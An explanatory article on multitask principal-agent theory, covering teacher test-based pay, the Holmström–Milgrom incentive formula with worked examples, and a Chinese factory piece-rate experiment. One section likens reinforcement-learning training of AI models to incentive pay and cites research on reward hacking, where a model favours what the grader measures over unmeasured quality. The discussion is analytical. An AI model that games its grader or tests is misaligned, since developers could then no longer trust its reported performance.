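# Multitask principal-agent theory and the neglect of hard-to-measure investment

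## What is the multitask principal-agent problem?

The multitask principal-agent problem arises when one party does several kinds of work for another, and the party that pays can measure only some of that work. Tying pay closely to the measured work can then draw effort away from the rest. The problem belongs to contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how people design agreements when their interests differ. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard treatment in 1991.

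Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, introduced the problem through a dispute of the time over whether schools should pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and take more interest in their pupils' success. Opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written expression in order to drill the narrow basic skills that standardised exams cover. They argued that a fixed wage with no incentive was better than pay based on the few parts of a pupil's achievement that a school can measure.

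Both camps assumed that teachers respond to money. The opponents' forecast depends on this, since a teacher indifferent to the bonus would have no reason to neglect anything. The camps differed over where the extra effort would come from. Supporters pictured teaching as a single activity that a school gets more or less of, while opponents pictured several activities competing for the same hours. The opponents' objection therefore holds only if the untested work matters and test preparation takes time from it. If practice in basic reading also made it easier to teach reasoning, the objection would be much weaker.

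Holmström and Milgrom's argument does not require anyone to cheat. They mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils the answers to statewide tests to raise her own performance rating. But a teacher who replaces a class debate with another practice paper breaks no rule, and may be doing exactly what the pay scheme encourages.

Economists call the school the principal, meaning the party that wants the work done and sets the pay. The teacher is the agent, who does the work and decides how to divide effort among its parts. "Effort" is meant broadly, and Holmström (2016) warns against taking the word literally in his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*. He applies the same framework to a lawyer serving a client, a doctor treating a patient and a chief executive answering to a board.

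The principal usually cannot observe effort directly, and so bases pay on a performance measure, such as a test score or a sales total. These measures contain noise, meaning variation that the agent does not control. For example, a class may score badly because of a flu outbreak in exam week. Incentive strength, often written as the Greek letter alpha, is how much pay rises for each extra unit of measured performance. It is zero for a fixed wage and positive for a sales commission or a piece rate, which is a set payment for each unit produced.

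A measure can also be precise but distorted, meaning that what it rewards does not match what the principal values. Holmström's example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that pushed its branch managers hard to sell more products to existing customers and checked their figures daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The count of accounts had little noise, since an account is either open or not, but an empty account was worth almost nothing to the bank. According to figures Holmström cites, the sham accounts brought in about $2.6 million, and Wells Fargo paid $185 million in penalties.

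### Risk and incentives in a job with one task

Economists had a well-developed theory of incentive pay before 1991, but it mostly dealt with an agent who has a single task. The theory starts from two facts. The agent dislikes extra work, at least beyond some base level, so the principal has to offer something in return for it. The performance measure is also noisy, so pay based on it varies partly for reasons unrelated to the agent's effort.

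Most people dislike having their income swing like this. Consider a salesperson who earns only commission in a town where the main employer shuts down. Her income collapses although she works as hard as before. If she can foresee that danger, she will not take the job unless the average pay is high enough to make up for it. So the principal pays for the risk that the incentive creates. A stronger incentive brings more effort but also raises the average pay needed to compensate for risk, and the best contract balances the two.

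Incentives should therefore be weaker where the measure is noisier or the agent is more averse to risk, and stronger where the agent responds more readily to pay. The tension disappears in two special cases. If there is no noise, the principal can offer a fixed wage on condition that the agent delivers the agreed result. If the agent does not mind risk, the principal can in effect rent the business to the agent, who keeps whatever it earns beyond the rent.

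Insurance poses the same difficulty. *The Prize in Economic Sciences 2016* (2016), the Nobel Prize organisation's plain-language guide to the award, gives the example of a motorist. Full insurance would cover all of the motorist's losses from an accident, but a fully insured driver may become careless, so insurers leave part of the loss with the driver. An employer who offers a fixed salary also provides insurance, but weakens the worker's incentive to perform.

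On this single-task view, the only drawback of strong incentive pay is the risk the agent bears, and the natural remedy is to measure performance better. For instance, a firm can tie a manager's pay to its share price relative to those of similar firms. This removes much of the luck that comes from the wider economy, so the firm can strengthen the incentive without adding as much risk.

### The puzzle of the fixed wage

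Holmström and Milgrom called it a puzzle for the theory that employment contracts so often specify fixed wages and that incentives inside firms are so weak compared with those of the market. If risk were the only drawback of incentive pay, pay should follow output closely wherever an employer can measure output well and workers respond to money. A quarter of a century later, Holmström still described most employees as being on fixed pay.

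The Bureau of Labor Statistics distinguishes the two kinds of pay in a similar way. Its *A look at incentive-based versus time-based pay in 2016* (2017) counts commissions, production bonuses and piece rates as incentive-based pay, and hourly, weekly or annual rates as time-based. Data on bonuses give a rough idea of how common looser incentives are. Nezaj, in *The disappearing annual bonus*, examined payroll records for some 12 million American workers at employers with 50 or more staff, and found that fewer than half receive a bonus in a given year. The share with a strong incentive could be much smaller, because a bonus may depend only weakly on the worker's own output, although a count of bonuses may also miss people on commission.

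Particular cases are harder to explain away than totals. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed wage. The editor can count the reporter's words as exactly as the freelancer's, so noise in the count cannot explain why their pay differs. Delays in home renovation are frequent and can badly disrupt a household, and anyone can see whether the kitchen was ready on the agreed date. Yet contracts for home remodelling seldom reward finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings commonly do.

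Holmström and Milgrom's answer is that pay influences which duties an agent with several of them will favour, as well as sharing risk and encouraging hard work. The householder wants the builder to be punctual, but also wants courtesy, attention to detail and good advice, which are difficult to write into a contract. A bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to work faster and neglect these other qualities. A commercial buyer deals with more standardised work and can specify and check its quality, so rewarding speed carries less risk that quality will suffer. Holmström and Milgrom concede that another explanation is also plausible. Householders often change the design halfway through, which would void a deadline clause anyway.

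An employer cannot choose the right incentive for one task by looking at that task alone. The case for rewarding a task weakens as the other tasks that compete for the agent's time become harder to measure. It may be best not to base pay on a measure at all, even a perfectly accurate one, and Holmström and Milgrom prove that under some conditions a fixed wage is the best contract. In the older view, a more accurate measure was always a reason to tie pay more closely to it.

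Holmström and Milgrom assume that a worker may take some pleasure in the job up to a limit, and needs an incentive only to go beyond it. Under a fixed wage, such a worker makes a moderate effort and gains nothing by favouring one duty over another, so he is willing to divide his time as the employer asks. The employer gets less total effort, but it is better divided among the duties. A fixed wage would work poorly if people did nothing without a bonus, so its value depends on how much they do unprompted, which surely differs a great deal between jobs.

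Other explanations of the puzzle can be true at the same time. Holmström credits the economist Oliver Williamson with suggesting that performance measures are less trustworthy inside a firm than in a market. The basic worry was also not new in 1991. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published a well-known article on the folly of rewarding one thing while hoping for another. Multitask theory added an account of when this folly is serious and what an employer can do besides adjusting the bonus.

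### Investment and the horizon

One kind of work that incentive pay can crowd out is investment, which here means effort that adds little to present output but raises later output. Holmström and Milgrom give the example of a factory worker who has to produce goods and also care for the machine that makes them.

Suppose the employer pays this worker by the piece. A worker who spends an hour cleaning and oiling the machine immediately loses an hour's piece-rate earnings. The maintenance helps the machine run well next spring, but by then the worker may have moved to another machine or another firm, and someone else will collect the piece rate on the extra output. Neglecting the machine can therefore be sensible for the worker. Checking the quality of the goods does not prevent this, since a worker can make flawless parts while wearing the machine down.

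A worker's incentive to maintain a machine depends largely on the horizon, the period whose results count toward the worker's pay. If pay this week depends only on this week's output, the horizon is a week, and almost all of the return on maintenance comes later. A worker who expected to run the same machine at the same piece rate for ten years would have a much longer horizon and a reason of her own to look after it.

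Even over a longer horizon, credit is hard to assign. When a machine breaks down, the cause may be one worker's neglect, another's rough handling or a faulty part. The machine's condition before it breaks is also hard to value. Holmström and Milgrom point out that accountants mostly value assets by writing down the original cost on a fixed schedule, which gives a well-maintained machine and an abused one of the same age the same book value. An employer therefore cannot use book value to pay workers for good maintenance.

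The same pattern occurs outside factories. A salesperson can press for an order today or build the goodwill that brings orders next year. The Nobel Prize guide describes a manager whose performance pay emphasizes short-term cash flow and who may therefore neglect the company's long-term health.

### Training an AI system by reward

Artificial intelligence (AI) developers now use rewards on a large scale, in a procedure that resembles incentive pay. In AI, a "model" is the trained system itself, whereas economists use the word for a simplified theory. An "AI agent" usually means a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight, while an "agent" in economics is the party that does the work for a principal.

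A current AI model is a very large network of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the model does better at some objective. Developers first train a model on very large collections of data such as text and images, then train it further in a stage known as post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, earlier gains in capability came largely from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

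Reinforcement learning, an important form of post-training, trains a model by reward. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for the newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, describe how it works for language models. The developer gives the model a task and a set of actions it can take, such as running code, searching documents or clicking buttons. The model attempts the task, and a grader, usually automatic, scores the attempt. This score is the reward. The training procedure then changes the model's weights to make the steps that led to high scores more likely.

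In a software task, the model receives code with a bug in it and a set of failing tests. It reads files, edits them and runs programs until it finishes. The grader then runs the tests and checks that they pass. In an office task, the model might build a summary table in a spreadsheet, and the grader compares the result with a reference solution. When no mechanical check exists, a second language model can grade the attempt against a written list of criteria.

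An episode is one scored attempt at a task. In a software toolkit documented by AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, each episode begins when the program resets the task to its starting state and continues action by action until the task reaches an end state.

In a common training method, the model tries the same task many times, and the procedure shifts its weights toward the attempts that scored better than the others. If every attempt passes or every attempt fails, the scores are all the same and the model learns nothing from that task. Several of the people Barber and Denain interviewed therefore wanted tasks on which the model succeeds at least occasionally, for example once in 64 or 128 attempts. Similarly, two repairs that pass the same tests earn the same reward, even if one leaves the code much easier to work on later.

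Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, draw a formal correspondence between training and employment, in which the developer is the principal, the model is the agent and the grader supplies the performance measure. If the reward covers a single attempt, the horizon is one episode. The correspondence is weaker for risk, because a model doesn't need a higher average reward to make up for a noisy grader. The cost of compensating the agent for risk, which is central to the single-task theory, therefore has no obvious counterpart in training. The multitask argument is less exposed to this objection, because Holmström and Milgrom show that strong pay incentives can misdirect effort even when the agent is indifferent to risk.

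## How does paying for one task change effort on another?

A bonus for one task reduces effort on another when the two compete for the agent's time or energy, and increases it when work on the first task makes the second easier. Holmström and Milgrom modeled this and derived a formula for the best incentive strength. The formula shows which features of a job make a bonus harmful.

### The linear model

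A teacher divides her effort between basic skills, which the school tests, and reasoning, which it cannot test. She puts effort t₁ into basic skills and t₂ into reasoning. Both kinds of teaching are valuable to the school, and B(t₁, t₂) is their combined value in money.

The effort also has a private cost to the teacher, C(t₁, t₂), which is her tiredness and lost free time minus any satisfaction she gets from the work. It can be negative for someone who would happily do a little teaching unpaid. Each extra unit of effort adds more to C than the one before.

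The school sees only a test result, x:

x = t₁ + ε

Here ε is noise that averages zero, and its variance σ² measures how widely it spreads around zero. The school pays the teacher αx + β, where α is the incentive strength and β is a fixed amount. This pay is linear because each extra point on the test adds the same amount.

Under standard assumptions about the teacher's preferences and the noise, she would give up ½rα²σ² of her average income to avoid the risk, where r measures her risk aversion. Doubling α therefore quadruples this amount.

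The teacher's gain from the job is her average pay minus the costs of effort and risk, or αt₁ + β − C − ½rα²σ². The school's gain is B − αt₁ − β. Pay drops out when we add the two gains together, because it only moves money from one party to the other:

joint surplus = B(t₁, t₂) − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

The best contract sets α to maximize this surplus. Gibbons (2001) explains why in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*. If the two parties agreed on any other α, both could gain by switching to the best one and using the fixed part of pay to share the increase.

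Many real bonus schemes have a threshold instead of a constant rate. Gibbons recounts that James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that a threshold can do better than any linear scheme if the agent acts only once. The agent gets a good wage if output reaches the threshold and a very poor one if it does not. Fear of the poor wage makes her work, but she almost always earns the good one, so she bears little risk. But an agent who works all year and can see her running total will stop trying once she has passed the threshold. Holmström and Milgrom proved in 1987 that linear pay is best in a setting where the agent chooses her effort continuously and watches her results accumulate.

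That proof needs strong assumptions, including that work done today affects only today's output, which is untrue of investment. Holmström and Milgrom consider the model best suited to pay over a short period, like a month or a quarter, and acknowledge that they apply it beyond that. Doing so seems acceptable for studying how an agent divides her effort, because any scheme that pays more for a higher x and nothing for t₂ gives her a reason to favour t₁, whether or not linear pay is the best possible.

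### How the agent responds

The teacher keeps adding effort on basic skills until one more unit would cost her as much as it pays. Write C₁ for the cost of a little more t₁, and C₂ for the cost of a little more t₂. Her choices then satisfy two conditions:

C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

Under the second condition, she teaches reasoning up to the point where any more would be a burden, since nobody pays her for it. She teaches it at all only because she finds some of the work worthwhile in itself. Economists can usually ignore such unpaid effort in a model with one task, because it does not affect the best contract, but it matters a great deal in a model with two, because a bonus for the other task can displace it.

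Now suppose the school raises α slightly. The teacher does more t₁, and what happens to t₂ depends on a quantity called C₁₂, which is how much an extra unit of t₁ adds to the cost of a little more t₂. If C₁₂ is positive, an afternoon of test practice leaves her more tired or with less time, and reasoning lessons become more costly to her. This is effort substitution. She cuts back on reasoning until C₂ is zero again. Each extra unit of t₁ changes t₂ by

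−C₁₂ / C₂₂

where C₂₂ is how quickly reasoning lessons become more costly as she gives more of them. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements and t₂ rises along with t₁. For instance, the pupils' better reading might make a class debate easier to run. If C₁₂ is zero, the bonus leaves t₂ unchanged.

The size of the teacher's response also matters. To get one more unit of t₁, the school has to raise α by the amount

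D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂

where C₁₁ is how quickly basic-skills teaching becomes more costly as she does more of it. The subtracted term appears because she can adjust t₂ at the same time, which makes it easier for her to change t₁. A small D means that she responds strongly to money.

### The best incentive strength

The school can find the best α by working out how one more unit of t₁ changes the joint surplus. The extra unit adds B₁, the value of a little more basic-skills teaching. It also changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, and since each unit of t₂ is worth B₂, this lowers the surplus by B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ if the tasks compete. The teacher's cost of effort rises by α, since C₁ = α. The change in t₂ doesn't affect her cost at the margin, since C₂ = 0. The cost of risk rises by rασ² per unit of α, or rασ²D per unit of t₁.

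At the best α the gains and losses balance:

B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ − α = rασ²D

Solving for α and writing D out in full gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

α = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

The denominator contains the single-task trade-off between effort and risk. When C₁₂ is zero, the formula reduces to B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), and the school can set the bonus for basic skills without considering reasoning skills.

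The new part is the numerator, which is the value of the measured task minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. A more accurate test lowers σ² and shrinks the denominator, but it doesn't change the numerator. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the best α is below B₁ whenever the tasks compete and reasoning matters.

Holmström and Milgrom also describe the result in terms of opportunity cost, meaning what the agent gives up by choosing one activity over another. An employer can encourage a task by paying for it or by paying less for tasks that compete with it for the agent's effort. The school cannot pay for reasoning because reasoning cannot be measured, so it can use pay to encourage reasoning only by reducing the bonus for test scores.

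Only the interaction in the teacher's costs counts. Pupils may reason better once they read well, so that each skill makes the other more valuable to the school. This can change B₁ and B₂, but the formula has no separate term for it. The teacher responds to her own costs and pay, and a benefit that goes entirely to the school is part of neither.

The derivation assumes that the agent does some of both tasks. Holmström and Milgrom note a complication when even the first minute of a task is unpleasant. The agent won't start such a task until α is high enough to compensate her for that first minute, so a tiny bonus has no effect. An α that high already exposes her to substantial income risk, so it can be better to offer no incentive for the task than a weak one.

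### A worked example

Suppose that the teacher's private cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more she does of it. The term ½t₁t₂ makes each task more tiring the more she does of the other, and the last two terms represent the satisfaction she gets from teaching. Suppose also that the test has no noise and that the school values reasoning twice as much as basic skills, so that B = t₁ + 2t₂.

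The teacher's two conditions become

t₁ + ½t₂ − 1 = α and t₂ + ½t₁ − 1 = 0

and solving them gives t₁ = (2 + 4α)/3 and t₂ = (2 − 2α)/3. The results for three values of α are as follows.

| Incentive strength (α) | Measured effort (t₁) | Unmeasured effort (t₂) | Value to the school (B) | Teacher's cost (C) | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2.00 | −0.67 | 2.67 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.50 | 2.50 |
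| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Measured effort triples as α goes from 0 to 1, and with no noise the test scores triple too. But the value to the school stays at 2, because each extra unit of basic-skills teaching displaces half a unit of reasoning, which is worth twice as much per unit. The teacher also loses the satisfaction she got from a moderate workload, and the school has to make up for that in her pay. The best contract is therefore a fixed wage, although the bonus would look like a great success to anyone who saw only the scores. The formula gives the same result, since its numerator is 1 − 2 × ½ = 0.

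A fixed wage is still far from ideal in this example. If the school could measure and reward both tasks, the teacher would put 0.67 units into basic skills and 2.67 into reasoning, and the surplus would be 4.67. Under the fixed wage, the teacher happens to put the ideal amount into basic skills but only a quarter of the ideal amount into reasoning. The fixed wage is the best contract only because the school has no way to reward the teacher for teaching more reasoning.

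If the school cares less about reasoning, so that B = t₁ + t₂, the numerator is 1 − ½ and the best α becomes 0.5. The surplus is then about 2.17, compared with 2 under either a fixed wage or an α of 1. A moderate bonus is worthwhile here because the basic skills it adds are worth more than the reasoning it displaces. Noise would lower the best α further. D is ¾ with these costs, so if rσ² were 4/3, the best α would fall to 0.25.

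If the school values reasoning more highly, with B = t₁ + 2.5t₂, the formula gives an α of −0.25. The school would then dock the teacher's pay for good test results so that she spends more time on reasoning, and the surplus would rise from 3.00 to 3.04. This would hardly work in practice, because a teacher whose pay falls when her pupils' scores rise can tell them to leave some questions blank. Holmström and Milgrom point out that, in general, if the agent can lower measured performance at no cost to herself, the principal cannot usefully penalize high performance, and the best feasible α is zero. So the fixed wage in the first example is best whenever reasoning is worth at least twice as much as basic skills.

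Suppose the tasks help each other, so that the competing term is −½t₁t₂ instead of +½t₁t₂. With B = t₁ + 2t₂ again, the best α is now 2, double the direct value of a unit of basic-skills teaching, because each extra unit also raises the teaching of reasoning by half a unit, which is worth just as much. Supporters of test-based pay would be right about a school like this one, since moving from a fixed wage to this bonus raises t₁ from 2 to 4.67, t₂ from 2 to 3.33, and the surplus from 8 to 10.67.

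Finally, if the tasks compete as before but the teacher gets no satisfaction from them, −t₁ and −t₂ drop out of her costs, and she teaches no reasoning however much the school pays for test scores. The bonus then has no reasoning instruction to displace, so the best α is 1. The harm done by a bonus therefore depends on how much untested work the teacher would do without one. A school can't learn this from test scores, nor how strongly the tasks compete, so it would have to look at the untested work directly to tell which case it is in.

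### When a fixed wage is best

In the worked example, the fixed wage follows from particular numbers. Holmström and Milgrom's Proposition 1 extends the result to a whole class of jobs, even if the agent does not mind risk. In their home builder example, let t₁ now be the builder's attention to finishing on time, and t₂ his attention to the qualities that the householder cannot measure.

The proposition needs assumptions about the builder's costs, the householder's values and the builder's attitude to work:

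- The two kinds of attention are perfect substitutes for the builder. His cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, so moving an hour from one to the other makes no difference to him.
- The unmeasured work is essential to the householder. If t₂ is zero, the job is worth nothing to her, however punctual the builder is.
- The builder works willingly up to some total T, the amount at which his cost is lowest. On a fixed wage he works exactly that much and divides it as the householder asks.

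The proof compares the possible contracts. Under a fixed wage, α is zero and the builder supplies T hours. The householder asks for the split of those hours that she values most. That split has positive value, and the builder bears no risk.

Suppose instead that α is positive. As long as t₂ is above zero, the builder can earn more without working longer by moving time from t₂ to t₁. He therefore reduces t₂ to zero, which makes the job worth nothing to the householder. The work is also no less burdensome to him than under the fixed wage, because T was already the total he found least burdensome. The joint surplus is therefore smaller than under the fixed wage, and the loss is larger if he dislikes risk.

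A negative α does not help the householder either. The builder then spends T hours on unmeasured work and none on measured work, a split the householder could have asked for under a fixed wage. This completes the proof, which does not require r to be above zero.

Letting a risk-neutral agent keep whatever the job earns works when there is a single task, but it fails for the renovation. The value goes to the householder, who lives in the house, and the householder and the agent cannot write a contract on a value they cannot measure.

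Even a small bonus for punctuality can draw all of the builder's effort away from everything else. Suppose T is 2, the builder's cost is ½(t₁ + t₂ − 2)², and the job is worth √(t₂(1 + t₁)) to the householder. Under a fixed wage, she asks for 0.5 units of punctuality and 1.5 of everything else, and the surplus is 1.5. If she offers a bonus with an α of only 0.1, the builder puts 2.1 units into punctuality and none into anything else, and the surplus falls just below zero.

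A small bonus for finishing on time might make a real builder a little brusque, but he would hardly stop caring about the quality of the work. The model predicts an abrupt shift in effort because it assumes that the two tasks are perfect substitutes. Most people find the tenth hour of one activity more tiresome than the first hour of another, so they have a reason to keep doing some of each. Effort then shifts gradually, as in the teacher example, and the best contract usually has a weak incentive instead of none. Holmström and Milgrom say in a note to their related result on the care of machines and other assets that, with a more general cost function, an employee's commission need not be zero, although it is still smaller than an independent contractor's.

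The assumption that the unmeasured work is essential also matters a lot. If the builder's costs stay the same but the householder values both kinds of attention equally, so that B = t₁ + t₂, an α of 1 still makes the builder abandon the unmeasured work. But he works 3 units instead of 2, and the surplus rises from 2 to 2.5. Neglecting one task completely is acceptable if more work on another can make up for it.

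The most fragile assumption may be that the builder is indifferent between tasks when he is paid a fixed wage. If he enjoyed one task more, he could spend all his time on it, and the advantage of the fixed wage would shrink or vanish.

The agent's concern for his career could also upset this indifference. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, point out that teachers may have a reason to teach to the test even if no bonus depends on it. Good scores can suggest that a teacher is talented and lead to a later raise, or the school may use them to decide who teaches which class. The contract sets α at zero, but a teacher who thinks about her future behaves as if it were higher. So a fixed wage protects unmeasured work only if the measure does not otherwise affect the agent's prospects.

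### Distortion and noise

So far the performance measure has captured one task and missed the other completely, but most real measures capture some of both. A test of basic skills may reward reasoning a little, and a sales total may partly reflect good service. George Baker, an economist at Harvard, developed a more general way to describe how far a measure departs from what the principal wants. Holmström and Milgrom credit him with a result related to Proposition 1: when an accounting system gives the wrong weights to different contributions to profit, the employer's best response is to weaken incentives. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk, and treats many practical problems of incentive design as trade-offs between them.

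Gibbons sets out a simple version with two tasks. The agent's efforts on them, t₁ and t₂, are worth f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ to the principal, and the performance measure is g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ plus noise. On a graph with effort on the first task on the horizontal axis and effort on the second on the vertical axis, the arrow (f₁, f₂) points towards the mix of work that the principal values, and the arrow (g₁, g₂) points towards the mix that the measure rewards. The angle θ between the two arrows measures the distortion.

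Suppose that the agent's cost is ½t₁² + ½t₂² and that she does not mind risk. She then chooses t₁ = αg₁ and t₂ = αg₂, so her effort always follows the direction of the measure's arrow. A higher α makes her go further in that direction but cannot turn her towards a different one. The best α is

α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (length of f / length of g) × cos θ

The ratio of lengths corrects for the units of the measure. If a school marks its test out of 1,000 instead of 100, it should pay a tenth as much per point. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls to 0 when they are at right angles, where the best α is also zero. Substituting the best α into the surplus gives cos²θ times the surplus that would be possible if the principal could pay for value directly. The contract therefore loses half of that potential surplus at 45 degrees and three quarters of it at 60 degrees.

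Paying on a single number can therefore avoid distortion even if the job has many parts, as long as the number weights the parts in the same proportions as the principal does. Suppose the school that values t₁ + 2t₂ had a test on which an hour of reasoning lessons raised the score twice as much as an hour on basic skills. It could pay on that score alone and get exactly the mix it wanted. In the earlier example with competing tasks, using such a test would raise the surplus from 2.67 to the ideal 4.67. Test-based pay is difficult in practice because schools rarely have a test like this and cannot easily check whether they do.

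Distortion and effort substitution are different problems, though they often occur together. Gibbons notes that his cost function leaves out competition between the tasks. With that function, a school that values t₁ + 2t₂ and measures only t₁ should set α at 1. It gets only a fifth of the potential surplus, but the bonus does no harm, because time spent on basic skills doesn't reduce the time spent on reasoning. In the earlier example, the values and the test were the same but the tasks competed, and the best α was zero. A distorted measure alone makes a bonus less useful, but the bonus drives out work the agent would otherwise have done only if there is also effort substitution.

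A measure can also reward work that has no value. Gibbons cites the American retailer Sears, which paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs that customers authorised. Some mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary repairs. California officials prepared to close the shops, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. In the picture with the arrows, an unnecessary repair raises the measure but adds nothing to what the firm should want, and can even reduce it when the shops risk closure.

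A good performance measure leads the agent to do valuable things when her pay depends on it. A measure can fail this test even if it moves closely with what the principal cares about. Gibbons illustrates this with a company's earnings and its share price, which may be highly correlated because booms and recessions push both up and down together. But earnings reflect mostly short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager whose pay depends on earnings has a reason to ignore the long run. The principal can't detect this problem from the correlation, because data from before the pay scheme may not show how the agent would act under it.

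Gibbons's conclusion is that alignment is more important than noise. Adding risk to the model shows how far that is true. Kaarbøe and Olsen give the best incentive for an agent who dislikes risk as

α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂² + rσ²)

In the earlier example, where the principal values t₁ + 2t₂ and the cost function is the simple one, her surplus can be at most 2.5. Paying on a perfectly accurate measure of t₁ alone yields 0.5. Paying on a noisy measure of t₁ + 2t₂, with rσ² equal to 5, yields 1.25, even though the noise lowers the best α from 1 to 0.5. The noisy measure is better until rσ² reaches 20, so in this example alignment matters more than accuracy over a wide range of noise. Above 20, the accurate but distorted measure is better.

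If the cost of risk strongly influenced contracts, incentive pay should be less common in more uncertain settings. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (*Journal of Political Economy*, 2002) argues that there is little empirical support for this prediction, and that incentive pay can even increase with uncertainty. This casts doubt on the denominator of Holmström and Milgrom's formula as a guide to how employers set pay. The numerator, which contains the multitask argument, does not depend on the cost of risk.

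## Do workers paid by the piece neglect quality?

Some do, but most field experiments have found little or no loss of quality when employers pay for quantity. The clearest loss occurred in an experiment in Chinese factories, where managers counted each worker's output but could not tell whose work was faulty. In several of the other workplaces, the employer checked the work or made workers correct their own mistakes.

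Quantity and quality fit the multitask model well because a worker who hurries has less attention left for care. But the prediction that a piece rate reduces care is hard to test. Researchers can usually see the quality of the work only if the employer can too, in which case the worker probably knows that the employer can see it.

### Secret inspections in Fujian

In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) got around this difficulty by secretly inspecting the work. Between April 2009 and July 2012, they ran nine sessions at five firms in Fujian province, China. The 126 workers packed GPS attachments or clocks, assembled alarms, or made clock parts. The firms recorded how much each worker produced, but they inspected no more than 5% of the goods and kept no record of who had made each one, so careless workers ran little risk of being identified.

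A session usually took three days. On the first day, the researchers only measured normal output. On the second, half the workers, chosen at random, received a letter offering a bonus for each unit above an hourly target, and the other half received one thanking them for their hard work. The two groups swapped on the third day, so the researchers could compare each worker with and without the bonus offer. In one clock factory, the bonus was 0.2 yuan for every unit above 700 in an hour. Across the sessions, the target averaged 24% above normal output, and bonuses came to about 40% of base pay.

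The workers did not know they were in an experiment. Inspectors examined everything they made, either in a separate room or after the workers had gone home, and recorded who had made each item and in which hour. One unit could have several defects. For instance, a worker at the alarm factory had to fit a circuit into a plastic shell, label it, brush some items, fold the instruction sheet and pack everything into a box, and she could make a mistake at any step. The defect rate is the number of mistakes divided by the number of possible mistakes.

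The experiment produced more than 2,200 hourly observations. The bonus raised output by 16.2% and the defect rate by 72.4% compared with the letter of thanks alone. At firms that normally paid a flat hourly wage, output rose by 29.0% and the defect rate by 97.0%. At firms that already paid by the piece, output rose by only 3.7% and defects did not change significantly. The journal version, *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (Hong, Hossain and colleagues, 2018), also reports a statistically significant loss of quality only among workers on a flat wage.

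The defect rates themselves look less severe than the percentages. The table below shows the defect rates and the share of hours in which workers reached the bonus target.

| Usual pay | Defect rate, normal day | Defect rate, letter only | Defect rate, bonus | Hours on target, letter only | Hours on target, bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage | 1.90% | 2.37% | 3.16% | 51.1% | 87.1% |
| Piece rate | 0.13% | 0.12% | 0.13% | 23.2% | 30.5% |
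| All workers | 0.88% | 1.23% | 1.63% | 36.9% | 58.5% |

Between the letter and the bonus, the average defect rate rose by about a third, from 1.23% to 1.63%. The 72.4% figure is much larger because Hong and colleagues compared the logarithms of the rates. A quarter of the hourly observations had no defects, and zero has no logarithm, so they added one ten-millionth to every rate. On that scale, going from no defects to a rate of 1% counts about 17 times as much as going from 1% to 2%. The 72.4% figure therefore depends heavily on how often workers went an hour without a defect.

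They report that their findings hold for other small constants and for the plain defect rate. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly secure, although the difference between the two plain averages is not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). The plain rates are still a better guide to how much quality suffered.

A rise of less than one percentage point in the defect rate can also matter more than it appears to. If a product takes five steps to make and mistakes at each step are independent, a defect rate of 2.37% per step means that about 11 products in every 100 contain a mistake. At 3.16%, about 15 do. Output still rose after subtracting defects, but whether the bonus was worth paying depends on what a faulty alarm costs the firm, which the experiment did not measure.

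The letter of thanks also raised output, by about 9% over a normal day. In the logarithmic analysis the defect rate did not rise with it, and Hong and colleagues infer that these workers could speed up without becoming careless. On this reading, quality fell because the bonus rewarded quantity, not because the work went faster. The plain averages support this less well, since the defect rate among flat-wage workers rose from 1.90% to 2.37% with the letter alone. Hurrying itself may have caused some of the loss in quality.

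### Why did the bonus affect only some workers?

Hong and colleagues' explanation is that people on piece rates were already working close to their limit. They had a reason to work fast every day, so another bonus could not change much. People on a flat wage had been working more slowly and carefully, so a bonus could lead them to speed up more and take less care.

The basic multitask model does not imply a smaller response from workers already on piece rates. In the teacher example with quadratic costs, raising α from 0.5 to 1 shifts effort exactly as much as raising it from 0 to 0.5. Hong and colleagues get the smaller response by also assuming that effort becomes costly at an accelerating rate. This is plausible for physical work, where the last few units of an exhausting hour may be much harder than the first.

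The evidence for the explanation is weaker than that for the overall loss, because the researchers assigned the bonus at random but the firms had chosen their own base pay. The flat-wage workers packed and assembled goods, while the piece-rate workers wedged components into clocks or twined metal thread. Even on a normal day, the defect rate was about 14 times as high in the flat-wage group. The theory predicts the opposite, since piece rates should already have drawn effort away from care. So the tasks must have differed greatly in how easy they were to get wrong, which could also explain why the bonus had different effects.

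The target may also have been too high to motivate many of the workers on piece rates. They reached it in only 30.5% of their bonus hours, and anyone who did not expect to reach it had nothing to gain by rushing. This fits the idea that they were near their limit, but it also means that the experiment doesn't show how they would have behaved with a bonus they could earn more easily.

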